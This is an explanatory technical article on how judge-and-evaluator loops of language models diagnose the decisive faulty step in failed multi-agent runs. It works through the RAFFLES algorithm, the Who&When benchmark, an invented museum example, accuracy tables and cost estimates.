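# Judge and evaluator loops for diagnosing faults: how rounds of critique refine a proposed answer

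## What is being diagnosed, and why is one pass by a model often not enough?

A judge and evaluator loop is a method for finding where an AI agent's task went wrong. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and acting on their output. Often several agents with different roles share one task. When the result is wrong, someone has to identify the step that caused it. The records are long and people's time is expensive, so this work is increasingly given to another language model. In the loop, one model proposes a diagnosis, other model calls score and criticise it, and the first model tries again.

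In an invented example, a team of agents has to work out what a family of four will pay to enter a museum, and it takes nine steps, numbered 0 to 8. At step 2, the browsing agent opens last year's price list. At step 3, it misspells the museum's name in a note that nobody uses. At step 6, the coding agent correctly multiplies the old prices, and at step 8 the team reports a total that is too low. Nothing crashed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently, and an early bad decision may show only many steps later.

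The trace of such a run is the ordered record of every message, action and tool output, and each entry is a step. The judge is the model that reads the trace and proposes which step was at fault. An evaluator, or checker, is usually a separate model call that scores and criticises the judge's proposal. A round consists of one proposal and one set of evaluations. A single pass is a diagnosis from one model call, with no critique or revision, and is the baseline the loop has to beat. The task of finding the step at fault is called failure attribution. It is usually measured by step accuracy, the share of failed traces in which a method identifies exactly the step that human annotators labelled.

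### Which error counts

The museum run contains two mistakes, and only one of them matters. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a judge and evaluator system built at the bank Capital One, defines the difference formally. A step-level fault is any step that fails a local check. The fault is trivial if no replacement for that one action would have saved the run, as with the misspelling, and critical if some replacement would have. The test is to replace the action at the suspect step with a better one and let the run continue from there. If the run then succeeds, the fault was critical. The diagnosis is the decisive fault, which is the first critical one.

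In symbols, let τ be the trace and a_t the action at step t. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, let f(τ_t) be the probability that step t is wrong according to the local check, and let ε be a threshold for that probability. For a trace with Z(τ) = 0, the decisive fault is

t* = the smallest t for which f(τ_t) > ε and Z(τ | a_t := ã_t) = 1 for some action ã_t.

The notation with the bar stands for the trace that follows when ã_t replaces a_t. The idea comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which defines Z the other way round, with 1 for failure, and refers to correcting a "mistake" without a formal condition like the one on f. Without that condition, a blameless step could qualify, since anyone who knew the right total could make the museum run succeed by writing it into the plan at step 0. The word "smallest" is also needed,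 because replacing the total reported at step 8 would turn the run into a success too. *HPFA* (2026) justifies excluding such later steps on the grounds that they are consequences of the first point at which the run was still recoverable.

Under this definition, however, a failed run with two faults can have no decisive fault. Suppose the coding agent had also counted three people instead of four. Correcting the price list leaves the headcount wrong, and correcting the headcount leaves the prices wrong. If the rest of the run unfolds as before, both faults count as trivial. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because in their version the later actions also become correct. But a harmless slip made before the real error would then count as decisive, since everything after it becomes correct as well.

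### Why the judge has to guess

Applying the definition literally means rerunning the task. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this with agents in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where the same action in the same state always has the same effect. The software re-executes every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte. It then executes the proposed replacement and has the same agent continue from there, five times. An agent that gets a second try may succeed with no help from the diagnosis, so the software also repeats the procedure with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the correction. Few working systems allow any of this, because web pages change and sent e-mails can't be taken back.

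A failure can disappear on a rerun by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 536 failures from three multi-agent frameworks and reran the tasks with the model's sampling temperature at zero to keep its output as repeatable as possible. A plain rerun reproduced the same failure only 67.97% of the time. Feeding the recorded model and tool results back in raised this to 80.78%. So if someone edits a step and the old failure does not return on a rerun, the edit may not be the reason. Success by chance was rarer. Retrying the whole task, with or without feedback, repaired at most 6.90% of the failures within three attempts, which suggests that most of the failures that disappeared had turned into different ones.

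Even in a simulated environment, replaying a failed run may not reproduce it exactly. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark built on simulated applications. Under the declared settings, 42 replayed faithfully, and resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised that to 68. Much of that gap was cosmetic (login tokens printed different expiry times). Under the declared settings, 66 of the 71 replays matched the original runs in their final database changes and test verdict.

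Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents and looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. They found such a change in 66 of the failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still doable. Their criterion is stricter than the counterfactual one above, so the 11.1% is not an estimate of how many failures have a decisive fault. It does mean that for a large class of failures, the choice of which step to label as the fault is a convention.

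In practice, the judge reads the trace and reasons about what would have happened otherwise. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges that such a judge only approximates the counterfactual criterion. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe attributions made from a log alone as untested hypotheses. They also found failures that any one of several interventions could repair.

### The Who&When benchmark

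Most of the evidence on judge and evaluator loops for fault diagnosis comes from one dataset, Who&When, a set of 184 failed traces that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. The tasks are real-world questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench, that typically need web searches, files and some calculation. In 126 of the traces, an algorithm assembled a new team of agents for the question. These traces average 8.72 steps and never exceed 10. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrating agent directs a web surfer and other specialists. These traces average 50.60 steps, and the longest has 130.

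Three experts labelled the traces in three rounds. First they divided the traces among themselves and recorded the responsible agent, the step and the reason for each, marking any label they doubted. Next they discussed every doubtful label until all three agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Then each checked another's work. The work took about 84 hours in total, a little under half an hour per trace, and the experts doubted about 15 to 30% of their own labels.

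The annotators' guideline did not quite follow the formal definition. They were told to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, then a step by that agent. When two agents err, the one with the less serious mistake may have made the earliest critical fault. The annotators also chose labels by reading and discussion, without reruns, and Ma and colleagues later judged 14 of the 29 labels they reviewed to be uncertain. Step accuracy on Who&When therefore measures agreement with careful readers, and it is evidence about causes only to the extent that those readers were right.

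Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model as the judge. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole trace and identifies the agent and step at fault. In the step-by-step method, it receives the trace one step at a time, checks each new step for an error, and stops at the first one it finds. In binary search, it judges which half of the trace contains the decisive mistake, then receives only that half, and repeats this until one step remains. The table gives the 2025 scores, in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

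| Method | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.10 | 19.06 | 12.00 | 4.16 |
| All at once | 51.12 | 13.53 | 53.44 | 3.51 |
| Step by step | 26.02 | 15.31 | 32.75 | 8.77 |
| Binary search | 30.11 | 16.59 | 36.21 | 6.90 |

On the short traces, all three methods identified the right step less often than a random choice would. On the long traces, the best and worst methods differ by about three traces, too few to rank them. The agent scores are higher, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the web surfer is at fault in 33 of the 58 long traces, so always blaming it would score 57%, better than every method in the table. By their count, step 1 is the labeled step in 34 of the 126 short traces, so always answering "step 1" would have scored 27%. Although that rule is derived from the same labels that score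 it, it also beats GPT-4o's best result on the short traces when the judge did have the correct answer, which was 25.51%.

Another result from the original experiments supports using a loop. Zhang and colleagues used the all-at-once method to choose the agent, then ran the step-by-step method on that agent's steps alone. Step accuracy on the long traces rose to 12.28%, but this used about 149,000 tokens per trace, compared with 17,000 for a single reading of the whole trace. Newer models do far better with direct prompting alone. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 to 52% on short traces and 25 to 39% on long ones for five current commercial models.

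### What goes wrong in a single reading

The most obvious problem is length. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the hand-crafted traces into five bands, from 5–17 steps up to 93–130, accuracy fell as the traces grew, and in the longest band all three methods came close to zero. Some of the drop occurs because longer traces have more wrong steps to choose from. But *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a reason to expect a larger drop than that alone would cause: in a long trace, redundant material hides the relevant evidence, and the first error becomes harder to tell from its consequences. The all-at-once judge came within one step of the label in 12.07% of the long traces and within five steps in 43.10%. The second figure somewhat overstates the judge's ability to locate the error, because a window that wide covers most or all of the shortest traces. Even so,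 the judge often seems to find the right part of the trace but pick the wrong step, a mistake that a second pass might correct.

Judges also tend to pick steps near the beginning of a trace. Zhu and colleagues plotted the first guesses of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the long traces and found a spike in the early steps, up to step 5. The human labels were much more spread out, with steps 4, 8 and 12 the most common. Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the "lost in the middle" effect, seen in other tasks with long inputs, where models make poorer use of information in the middle of a text. The other is that their prompt asked for the "first mistake", which may have led the model to pick steps near the start. They did not separate the two effects, but the prompt would be much easier to fix.

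A judge can also mistake a symptom for its cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the step where a failure becomes visible need not be the decisive one. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example from Who&When. At step 12 the web surfer retrieves a table of film rankings, at step 16 another agent uses the table to compare two rankings, and at step 19 the resulting count appears. Step 16 is labeled as the decisive one. A judge that looks for where the wrong answer appears will choose step 19, and one that looks for where the data came from will choose step 12.

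Finding the faulty step often requires comparing it with other steps. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) describe an agent in a text game that declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step had noted that the book was not there. A judge needs that earlier step to see that the claim is false. On 311 traces of 30 steps, each with one inserted error, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 identified the step with the error in a single pass 56 to 59% of the time. Inserted errors tend to be cleaner than the ones agents make themselves, so this test is probably easier than diagnosing natural errors. On the AgentErrata benchmark, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports accuracy of only 2 to 4% for single-pass judges running on GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. A structured procedure, whose last stage compares rival explanations against evidence from the whole trace, reached 28 to 31%.

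The definition of a decisive fault helps explain why a single pass might not be enough. The judge must establish that the step is wrong, that no earlier error had already doomed the run, and that no later step repaired the damage. Each condition requires checking a different part of the trace. In a single pass, the model decides all three together, and nobody checks whether it examined the relevant parts.

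The loop splits that work up by joining two lines of research from 2023. One used language models to grade other models' output. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) follows this line through MT-Bench, where a model chose the better of two chatbot answers, and G-Eval, where it scored a text against written criteria. The other line, which includes Self-Refine and Reflexion, had a model revise its work using feedback. RAFFLES combined the two for fault diagnosis in 2025. Neither line began with failed traces, and a diagnosis is hard to grade by reading. The survey notes that the decisive evidence may lie outside the trace, in a database or on a live web page. A checker that reads only the same trace as the judge cannot supply that evidence.

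## How does a judge and evaluator loop run from first guess to verdict?

RAFFLES, the Capital One system, is a judge and evaluator loop whose algorithm and prompts are public. Zhu and colleagues posted the first version in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They built it to diagnose faults in finished runs and tested it mainly on Who&When. In each round, the judge proposes a candidate step and gives its reasons, three evaluators each examine one of those reasons, and a rule written in ordinary code compares the candidate with the log. The program adds up the four scores. The loop stops if the total is high enough; otherwise, the judge tries again with the criticism in its input.

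A round therefore takes four model calls, each of which loads the whole trace. The same model appears to fill all four roles, with a different prompt for each. None of the calls receives the correct answer to the agents' original question, so in the museum example the judge would be told that the reported total was wrong but not what it should have been. Loading the whole trace is feasible on Who&When, where the long traces average about 18,700 tokens, but not on a benchmark like TRAIL, where traces average 300,000 to 700,000 tokens, because the models in these experiments could take in at most 200,000. Instead of loading the full trace, a later Capital One design, *SAFARI* (2026), gives the model a short-term memory and tools to read and search parts of the trace.

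### What the judge has to argue

The judge outputs an agent, a step number and three short explanations, one for each condition in the definition of a decisive fault. It has to explain why the action was a mistake, why it was the first one that mattered, and why it was decisive. Zhu and colleagues instruct the judge to refer to the log where this makes an explanation clearer, which should also keep the explanations faithful to what happened.

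In the museum run, the judge could argue for step 2 by explaining that the price list was last year's, that steps 0 and 1 contain no error, and that nobody replaced the old prices afterwards.

The formal definition of a decisive mistake is counterfactual, whereas the prompt counts a mistake as decisive only if later agents neither corrected it nor could have corrected it. The prompt's condition is easier to apply because a reader can look for a correction in the trace but can only imagine how a different run would have gone. A museum run with both old prices and a wrong headcount has no decisive fault under the formal definition. Under the prompt's wording, the price list qualifies as the first uncorrected mistake that contributed to the wrong total.

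But any later agent could have noticed the date on the price list, so a judge that took the words "correctable by" literally would have to reject step 2, along with most other early mistakes.

The order of the judge's output matters too. The agent and the step number come before the explanations, and the prompt allows no text outside the required format. Because a language model writes its output in order, a model without a separate reasoning stage, such as Llama 3.3 70B, chooses a step before it writes any reasoning, and its explanations can only justify that choice. Zhu and colleagues used the opposite order for the evaluators, with the critique first and the score after it. From the second round on, the history in the judge's input includes the critiques, so the judge has some written reasoning to draw on before it answers. Some of the benefit of a second round may come simply from having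 that reasoning in the input.

### What the evaluators see

The three evaluator prompts are identical except for the phrase naming the argument to check. Each evaluator receives the whole trace, the candidate step, and the judge's explanation for one condition. It does not receive the history or the other evaluators' verdicts, so the three calls can run at the same time.

The prompt makes the evaluator a strict logic checker whose only purpose is to find flaws, inconsistencies and leaps in its partner's argument. It must ignore how plausible the conclusion sounds and consider only whether the argument holds. It then writes a short critique, which must identify the specific flaw if there is one, and gives an integer score from 0 to 100.

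This score is easy to misread because Zhu and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the main text of the paper, they connect it with the likelihood that the step was an error, but in the prompt they define it as confidence in the soundness of the judge's argument. An evaluator that follows the prompt should therefore give a low score when the judge supports the right step with vague remarks, and may give a high one when the judge supports the wrong step with specific details from the log.

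The scale also gives the same score, 0, to arguments that are too vague to check and arguments that the log contradicts, so the judge needs the critique to tell which problem it has. If the argument was vague, the judge should probably keep the step and explain it better, but if the log contradicts the argument, it should probably look for a different step.

Evaluators must also give a low score to anything they can't verify from the log. This rule is a reasonable guard against invented reasons, but it favours diagnoses of mistakes that leave plain evidence in the log. Suppose the price list in the museum run had carried no date. Step 2 would still be the decisive fault, but nothing in the log would show that the prices were old, so evaluators would have to give the correct diagnosis a low score.

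### The check against the log

The fourth evaluator is a rule that checks the candidate against the log. The judge outputs an agent and a step number, so the rule checks that the step exists and that the agent acted there. If the judge blamed the coding agent for step 2 of the museum run, the candidate would fail because the browsing agent acted at that step. Such mistakes are easy to make in a trace of 100 messages, and ordinary code can catch them without another model call.

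Human annotators also make the mistake of naming an agent and a step that don't match. In six of the 184 Who&When traces, three short and three long, Zhu and colleagues found that the labelled agent and step did not match the log. A judge that reproduced one of these labels exactly would fail a check against the log, but step accuracy would still count its answer as correct because that metric ignores the agent.

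### Totals, history and the two exits

In simplified form, the algorithm is as follows.

```
history = empty
for k = 0, 1, ..., K:
    step, reasons = judge(trace, history)
    for each of the three conditions:
        critique, score = evaluator(trace, step, reason for that condition)
    critique, score = log_check(trace, step)
    total = sum of the four scores
    add step, total and critiques to history
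    if total > 350: leave the loop
return the step with the highest total in history
```

The loop stops early if a candidate's total exceeds the confidence threshold of 350. Otherwise it runs until it reaches the round limit. In both cases, the last line of the pseudocode returns the candidate with the highest total, whichever round it came from. After an early stop, this is always the newest candidate, because every earlier one scored 350 or less.

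The three models can give at most 300 points between them, which is below the threshold for an early stop. If a match with the log earns 100 points and a mismatch 0, the maximum is 400, and the loop can stop early only when a candidate matches the log and gets more than 250 points from the models. That is an average of just over 83 each, although two perfect scores can make up for a third as low as 51. The loop can still return a step that failed the log check if the rounds run out and every other candidate has a lower total.

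The round limit K allows up to K + 1 rounds. Zhu and colleagues call K the maximum number of iterations, but their counter starts at 0 and the loop continues as long as the counter is no greater than K. Their main experiments use K = 2, which therefore allows three rounds and up to twelve model calls. They describe K = 0 as a single pass, which fits this reading. With K = 0, the evaluators' scores can't affect the answer because there is only one candidate.

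The published algorithm stores only the total and the critiques. The pseudocode above also stores the step, because a working program needs it to return the step with the highest total. The algorithm does not store the judge's explanations, although according to the caption of the paper's overview diagram, intermediate reasoning passes to later rounds. If the program leaves the explanations out, the judge in round 2 has to reconstruct its earlier argument from the objections to it.

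The history makes a second round different from the first. For every model except Claude, Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, so the same input should produce the same output. If Llama changes its answer in round 2, the history is almost certainly the reason, since nothing else in its input has changed. The printed judge prompt contains no advice on using the history and no rule against proposing a step that has already scored badly.

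The judge can therefore raise its total either by choosing another step or by arguing better for the same one. Arguing better is appropriate if the first explanation was merely vague, but not if the step itself was wrong. The evaluators can't easily detect that error because they aren't given the history, so an evaluator in round 2 has no record that an earlier call rejected the same step, or why. Withholding the history does keep old scores from influencing new ones, so an evaluator that was mistaken in round 1 isn't led by its earlier verdict to repeat the mistake.

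### A worked example

The following run and its scores are invented, and the run is a variant of the museum example, again with steps 0 to 8. At step 2, the browsing agent opens last year's price list, as before. This time a checking agent notices the date at step 4 and replaces the old prices with the current ones. The decisive fault occurs at step 5, when the planning agent writes down three visitors instead of four. The coding agent multiplies correctly at step 6, but the total the team reports at step 8 is too low.

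In round 1, the judge proposes step 2. It explains that the list was out of date, that nothing went wrong earlier, and that the team then calculated with the wrong prices. In round 2, after receiving the critiques, it proposes step 5.

| Round | Candidate | Is it a mistake? | Is it the first that matters? | Did it stay uncorrected? | Log check | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 2 | 90 | 85 | 40 | 100 | 315 | Continue |
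| 2 | Step 5 | 92 | 88 | 81 | 100 | 361 | Stop |

The first evaluator gives 90 because the list was out of date. The second gives 85 because there is no earlier mistake. That score is too generous, since the mistake must relate to the wrong outcome, and this one no longer did. The third evaluator looks for a correction, finds it at step 4, and gives 40. Its critique is that the team had the current prices from then on, so the price list can't explain the low total. The log check gives 100 because the browsing agent did act at step 2.

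The total of 315 is below the threshold, so the program adds the candidate, the total and the critiques to the history. If the prices were right from step 4 onwards, some other input to the calculation must have been wrong, so the judge looks for one and finds the headcount at step 5. The evaluators agree that three was the wrong number, that no earlier uncorrected mistake affected the total, and that nobody fixed the headcount afterwards. The new total is 361, so the loop stops and returns step 5.

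In round 1, only the third evaluator's score kept the loop going. The other three scores add up to 275, so anything above 75 from the third would have ended the loop with the wrong answer. An evaluator that missed the correction at step 4 could easily have given a score that high.

The loop could have taken its other exit if the third evaluator had given step 5 a score of 60. The total in round 2 would then have been 340, and with K = 2 the judge would have had one more try. If it had then chosen step 8, where the wrong total appears, and scored 300, the loop would have returned step 5, the best of its three candidates, even though none had passed the threshold. But if step 5 had scored only 310 in round 2, the loop would have returned step 2, which scored 315. Keeping the best total prevents a lower-scoring revision from replacing an early candidate, whether or not the early candidate is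 correct. The rule also has no minimum, so the loop would return a diagnosis even if the best total were 150. Anyone using the result should therefore look at the total as well as the step.

### When there is no decisive fault

The loop is also meant to be able to conclude that no step was decisive. If the judge proposes this and the evaluators' total for the proposal passes the threshold, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm can return "None" instead of a step number. This answer would be useful for failures such as those in Naagarajan and Streif's study in which the agent gave up.

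The printed prompt makes this result impossible, though, because it requires the judge to give an agent and a step number in every case and forbids empty values. If no step meets all the conditions, the judge has to choose the contribution that did most to set the wrong direction, which can even be an agent's approval of the answer without a final critical review. Given a trace of a successful run, this version would still name a faulty step, and the loop would return it once the rounds ran out, however low the evaluators had scored it.

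Requiring the judge to name a step doesn't lower scores on Who&When. Every trace there ends in failure and has a labelled step, so "None" would always count as wrong, while a forced guess is sometimes right. Using the loop on traces that might contain no fault would require changing both the judge's and the evaluators' prompts. The evaluators' instructions are for checking an argument that a particular step was at fault, and they don't fit an argument that no step was. The log check would also need a rule for a candidate with no step number.

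### What moves the judge to later steps

On the long Who&When traces, Llama's first guesses cluster in the early steps. Zhu and colleagues report that the third evaluator's critiques counteract this from round 2, leading the judge to reason more deeply and choose later steps, and that the distribution of guesses moves closer to that of the human labels.

None of the printed prompts includes an instruction to look later in the trace. If the third evaluator has this effect, it must be because deciding whether anyone corrected a mistake requires reading the steps that follow. When the evaluator finds a correction, its critique points the judge to a later part of the trace, as in the worked example. An early mistake also leaves more time for someone to correct it, so early candidates should fail this test more often than late ones. The ambiguous word "correctable" may add to the effect, because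 more agents had a chance to catch an earlier mistake.

The second evaluator works in the other direction. It checks that the candidate was the first relevant mistake, so its objections will tend to refer to earlier steps. The judge's prompt also keeps the "first mistake" wording in every round. Which influence is stronger on a given trace depends on what the evaluators find there.

The published evidence for the shift is a set of histograms of the judge's guesses in rounds 1 to 3. They support the claim that guesses move to later steps, but they do not isolate the third evaluator as the cause. They also leave out traces on which the loop has already stopped, so round 3 covers fewer traces than round 1. If the loop tends to stop sooner on traces where the judge proposed an early step, the remaining guesses would be later on average even if the judge never changed a guess. A better test would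 follow the same traces through every round, with and without the third evaluator.

### Adapting the loop to mathematics

Zhu and colleagues also ran the loop on ReasonEval, a collection of step-by-step mathematics solutions in which annotators marked the errors. The task is related to diagnosing a failed agent, but here the loop must find the first wrong step, whether or not that step affected the final answer. If a solution gives 7 × 8 as 54 in one line and uses 56 in the next, the loop should still pick the first line.

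The researchers dropped the condition that nobody corrected the mistake, along with its evaluator, because the condition would rule out such a case. In the prompts, they replaced references to agents with references to reasoning chains and kept the word "step". They reported leaving the other components unchanged, but some of those need attention too. The ReasonEval results include a score for whether the loop judges the whole solution correctly. This score makes sense only if the judge can report that it found no error, which a ban on empty answers would prevent.

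Dropping the third evaluator also removes the check that, according to the researchers, moves the judge's answer to later steps. If further rounds improve the results on mathematics, the improvement must have another cause, such as better arguments or objections from the two remaining models. The mathematics results therefore can't confirm the researchers' explanation for the shift on long agent traces.

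The change also creates a numerical problem. With one evaluator gone, two models and the log check can give at most 300 points, but the paper contains no new threshold to replace 350. If the threshold stayed at 350, the loop could never stop early on a mathematics problem and would always run every round, then return the candidate with the highest total. The researchers may have lowered the threshold without reporting it. Keeping the same proportion of the maximum would put it at 262.5.

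The choice of threshold can change the answer. Suppose the judge's first candidate scores 280. With a threshold of 262.5, the loop accepts it at once. With a threshold of 350, the judge has to try again, and a different step that scores 285 in round 2 or 3 replaces the first. Anyone reproducing the mathematics results has to choose between the two thresholds, and should report which one they used along with K.

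## How much accuracy do the extra rounds add, and at what cost?

A judge in a loop has two advantages over a judge in a plain single pass. It gets a more demanding prompt, which asks for a separate argument on each condition, and it can try again after criticism. Comparing the finished loop with a plain judge mixes the two effects. They can be separated by running the structured prompt with K = 0, where the evaluators can't affect the answer, and then raising K. Zhu and colleagues did this for mathematics, but they published no exact step accuracy at K = 0 for Who&When, so the evidence about repetition in fault diagnosis is indirect.

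### Structure and repetition in mathematics

The table gives step accuracy in percent on ReasonEval with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The plain judge used the benchmark's own prompt. MR-MATH-Invalid contains solutions with correct final answers but possibly faulty steps. MR-GSM8K contains solutions to school problems, including reversed problems, where the solver works back from the answer, and program-style problems, where the solution is code.

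| Problems | Plain judge | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-MATH-Invalid | 73.58 | 82.39 | 79.87 | 84.91 |
| MR-GSM8K, original | 75.46 | 82.65 | 83.00 | 83.78 |
| MR-GSM8K, reversed | 67.77 | 70.42 | 74.83 | 75.28 |
| MR-GSM8K, program-style | 64.86 | 72.97 | 80.18 | 83.33 |
| MR-GSM8K, all | 71.19 | 76.39 | 79.09 | 79.89 |

On the 159 solutions of MR-MATH-Invalid, the plain judge was right 117 times, and with the structured prompt it was right 131 times. A second round (K = 1) lowered the count to 127, and anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that repetition does harm. A third round raised it to 135. Of the 18 extra correct answers, structure therefore accounts for 14 and repetition for four.

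The split was much the same on the original GSM8K problems, where structure added 7.19 points and repetition added 1.13. But with this model, repetition added more than structure on the reversed problems (4.86 points to 2.65) and the program-style ones (10.36 to 8.11). Across all of MR-GSM8K, structure contributed about 60% of the gain.

Repetition helped the other two models much less. Between K = 0 and K = 2, Llama 3.3 70B gained 1.34 points on the original GSM8K problems, gained nothing on MR-MATH-Invalid, and lost 0.23 points on the reversed problems. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gained between 0.28 and 1.89 points from repetition, but on the reversed problems its finished loop scored 77.41%, a point below its plain judge.

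It is hard to say how much of this applies to failed agents, because the mathematics solutions average fewer than 200 words and the loop ran on them without its third evaluator.

### Scores on failed agent runs

On Who&When, the loop with Claude Sonnet 4 and K = 2 found 65 of 126 labelled steps (51.59%) on the short traces and 13 of 58 (22.41%) on the long ones. A plain judge on the same model found 37 (29.37%) and 2 (3.45%).

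However, the plain judge is a weak baseline on the long traces. Binary search with Claude found 12 of the 58, one fewer than the loop. With gpt-oss-20b, the step-by-step method tied with the loop at 13. The loop did better, finding 15, with Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model. The standard error of a score in this range is about three traces, so none of these differences means much.

Another useful baseline is a rule that ignores the content of the trace, and Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting every score as a gain over the best such rule. Always choosing the first step scores 16% on the short traces, and always choosing the last scores 12% on the long ones. The loop clearly beats both, and it also beats the 27% that always answering "step 1" would score on the short traces. On the long traces, Zhu and colleagues count steps 4 and 8 as the labelled step nine times each, so always answering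 "step 8" would find nine of the 58, against 13 for the loop. Choosing step 8 requires knowing the labels, but four traces is still a small lead for a method that reads each trace several times.

Part of the gain on short traces may come from better counting. With Llama 3.3 70B, the plain judge chose exactly the labelled step in 24 of the 126 short traces, and the loop did so in 55. If answers one step away also count, the plain judge is right in 62 and the loop in 74, so the loop's lead falls from 31 traces to 12. The plain prompt explains how to number the conversation's entries from 0, which suggests that the model had to count them itself. A miscount by one usually lands on a different agent's step, and the loop's rule for comparing the agent with the log would catch that error. On the long traces, the loop's lead disappears when answers up to three steps away count, with the plain judge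 right in 18 traces and the loop in 17.

Only one published result comes close to separating the effect of the loop's structure from the effect of repetition on Who&When. It used Llama on the short traces and counted answers within two steps of the correct one as correct. A plain judge scored 64.49%, while the loop started at 70.35% and reached 75.40% by its fourth round. That would divide the improvement almost equally between structure and repetition. But the two-step tolerance creates a window of five positions, which covers more than half of a nine-step trace, and the five-point gain from repetition amounts to about six traces.

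Raising K to 5, which allows six rounds, left Claude's score on the short traces at 51.59%. On the long traces, the score rose from 22.41% to 27.59%, the figure used in the paper's headline comparison with earlier methods. That gain is three traces out of 58, about the size of the standard error. The three traces may be real corrections, but a second run could easily have produced none.

### Whether later rounds correct mistakes

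Zhu and colleagues argue that repeated verification limits the spread of early errors through the loop. To support this, they report accuracy by round, the share of candidates that changed, and the share of wrong answers that never changed.

The paper claims that accuracy consistently improves from round to round, but the results it cites cover only GSM8K. In its plot for Who&When, Llama's average accuracy on the long traces, which most need a second look, falls in the second round, then recovers and levels off. The paper attributes the dip to the larger number of steps the judge has to choose from.

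The next table gives the share of traces in which the judge changed its candidate. Zhu and colleagues don't name the model behind these figures, though the surrounding analysis uses Llama.

| Between rounds | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 25.40% | 37.93% |
| 2 and 3 | 14.29% | 8.62% |
| 3 and 4 | 3.97% | 3.45% |
| 4 and 5 | 5.56% | 5.17% |

They interpret these changes as active correction, but a change of candidate can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, or one wrong answer with another. On the long traces, 22 candidates changed between rounds 1 and 2, the most in the table. If the model is Llama, accuracy also dipped between these rounds. Supporting their claim would require the number of changes from wrong to right and the number from right to wrong, and the paper gives neither. The table does show that most of the changes are over by round 3.

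At K = 2, the same wrong answer persisted through every round in 26 of the short traces (20.6%) and 10 of the long ones (17.2%). With each of the three main models, the loop ended with the wrong step in 45 or 46 of the 58 long traces, so in about 35 of those errors no single wrong answer lasted through every round. At most 27 long traces had a change of candidate in the first three rounds. If all these figures describe the same model, the evaluators must have accepted a wrong diagnosis before the rounds ran out in at least eight traces. In the remaining errors, the judge changed its answer and still ended up wrong.

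Zhu and colleagues attribute the persistent errors to overconfident evaluators. But a high total score ends the loop, so overconfident evaluators would normally stop it early. If a wrong candidate survives three full rounds, the evaluators have scored it too low to end the loop each time, and the judge has still proposed it again. This looks more like the judge failing to find a better step.

The evidence that extra rounds improve accuracy is weak. The loop revises its answers, and its final scores are well above those of a plain judge, but on long traces no published result shows that the revisions themselves help until perhaps the fourth round or later.

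### The price of a diagnosis

Zhu and colleagues estimate that diagnosing a trace with Claude Sonnet 4 costs $0.1188 if the trace is short and $0.306 if it is long. They assume two rounds, although K = 2 allows three. They also assume that one round on a long trace uses about 41,000 input tokens. The number should be nearer 70,000, because four calls each load the whole trace. At the same prices, two rounds on a long trace would then cost about $0.47.

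Either sum is small compared with the cost of an engineer. Zhu and colleagues assume that an engineer at $50 an hour spends three minutes on a short trace and ten on a long one, and they put the cost at $2.50 and $12.50, though ten minutes at that rate is $8.33. But the loop's diagnosis is wrong three times out of four on long traces, so an engineer still has to read the trace, and the loop replaces less of that work than the cost comparison suggests.

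The delay is also modest. With the three evaluators running at the same time, a diagnosis with Claude took 15.55 seconds on short traces and 29.15 seconds on long ones, while a plain judge took 5.94 and 8.49 seconds. Reading a long trace step by step took 200 seconds. Half a minute hardly matters for work done after a failure. It matters more whether a cheaper automated method would work as well.

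### Reruns against a single structured prompt

One such method is A2P, short for "Abduct, Act, Predict". In a single call, it prompts the model to infer the hidden cause of the failure, propose a correction, and predict what would have followed. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, its published step accuracy is 47.46% on the short traces and 29.31% on the long ones. The long-trace figure is higher than the loop's best. Zhu and colleagues list A2P in an appendix among methods that need simulation and leave it out of their main comparison, although the simulation happens only in the model's reasoning.

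*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran both methods on the same newer models. Its own method also uses one call, but ordinary code reorganises the trace first. The code starts from the final result and works backwards, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. The model receives the steps found this way in detail, with references in place of repeated text, and a brief overview of the other steps. The table shows step accuracy in percent on Who&When with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

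| Method | Short traces | Long traces | Overall | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single pass | 39.68 | 3.45 | 28.26 | 12,400 |
| A2P | 50.00 | 29.31 | 43.48 | 13,300 |
| RAFFLES | 47.62 | 36.21 | 44.02 | 53,500 |
| CoLFA | 52.38 | 32.76 | 46.20 | 10,700 |

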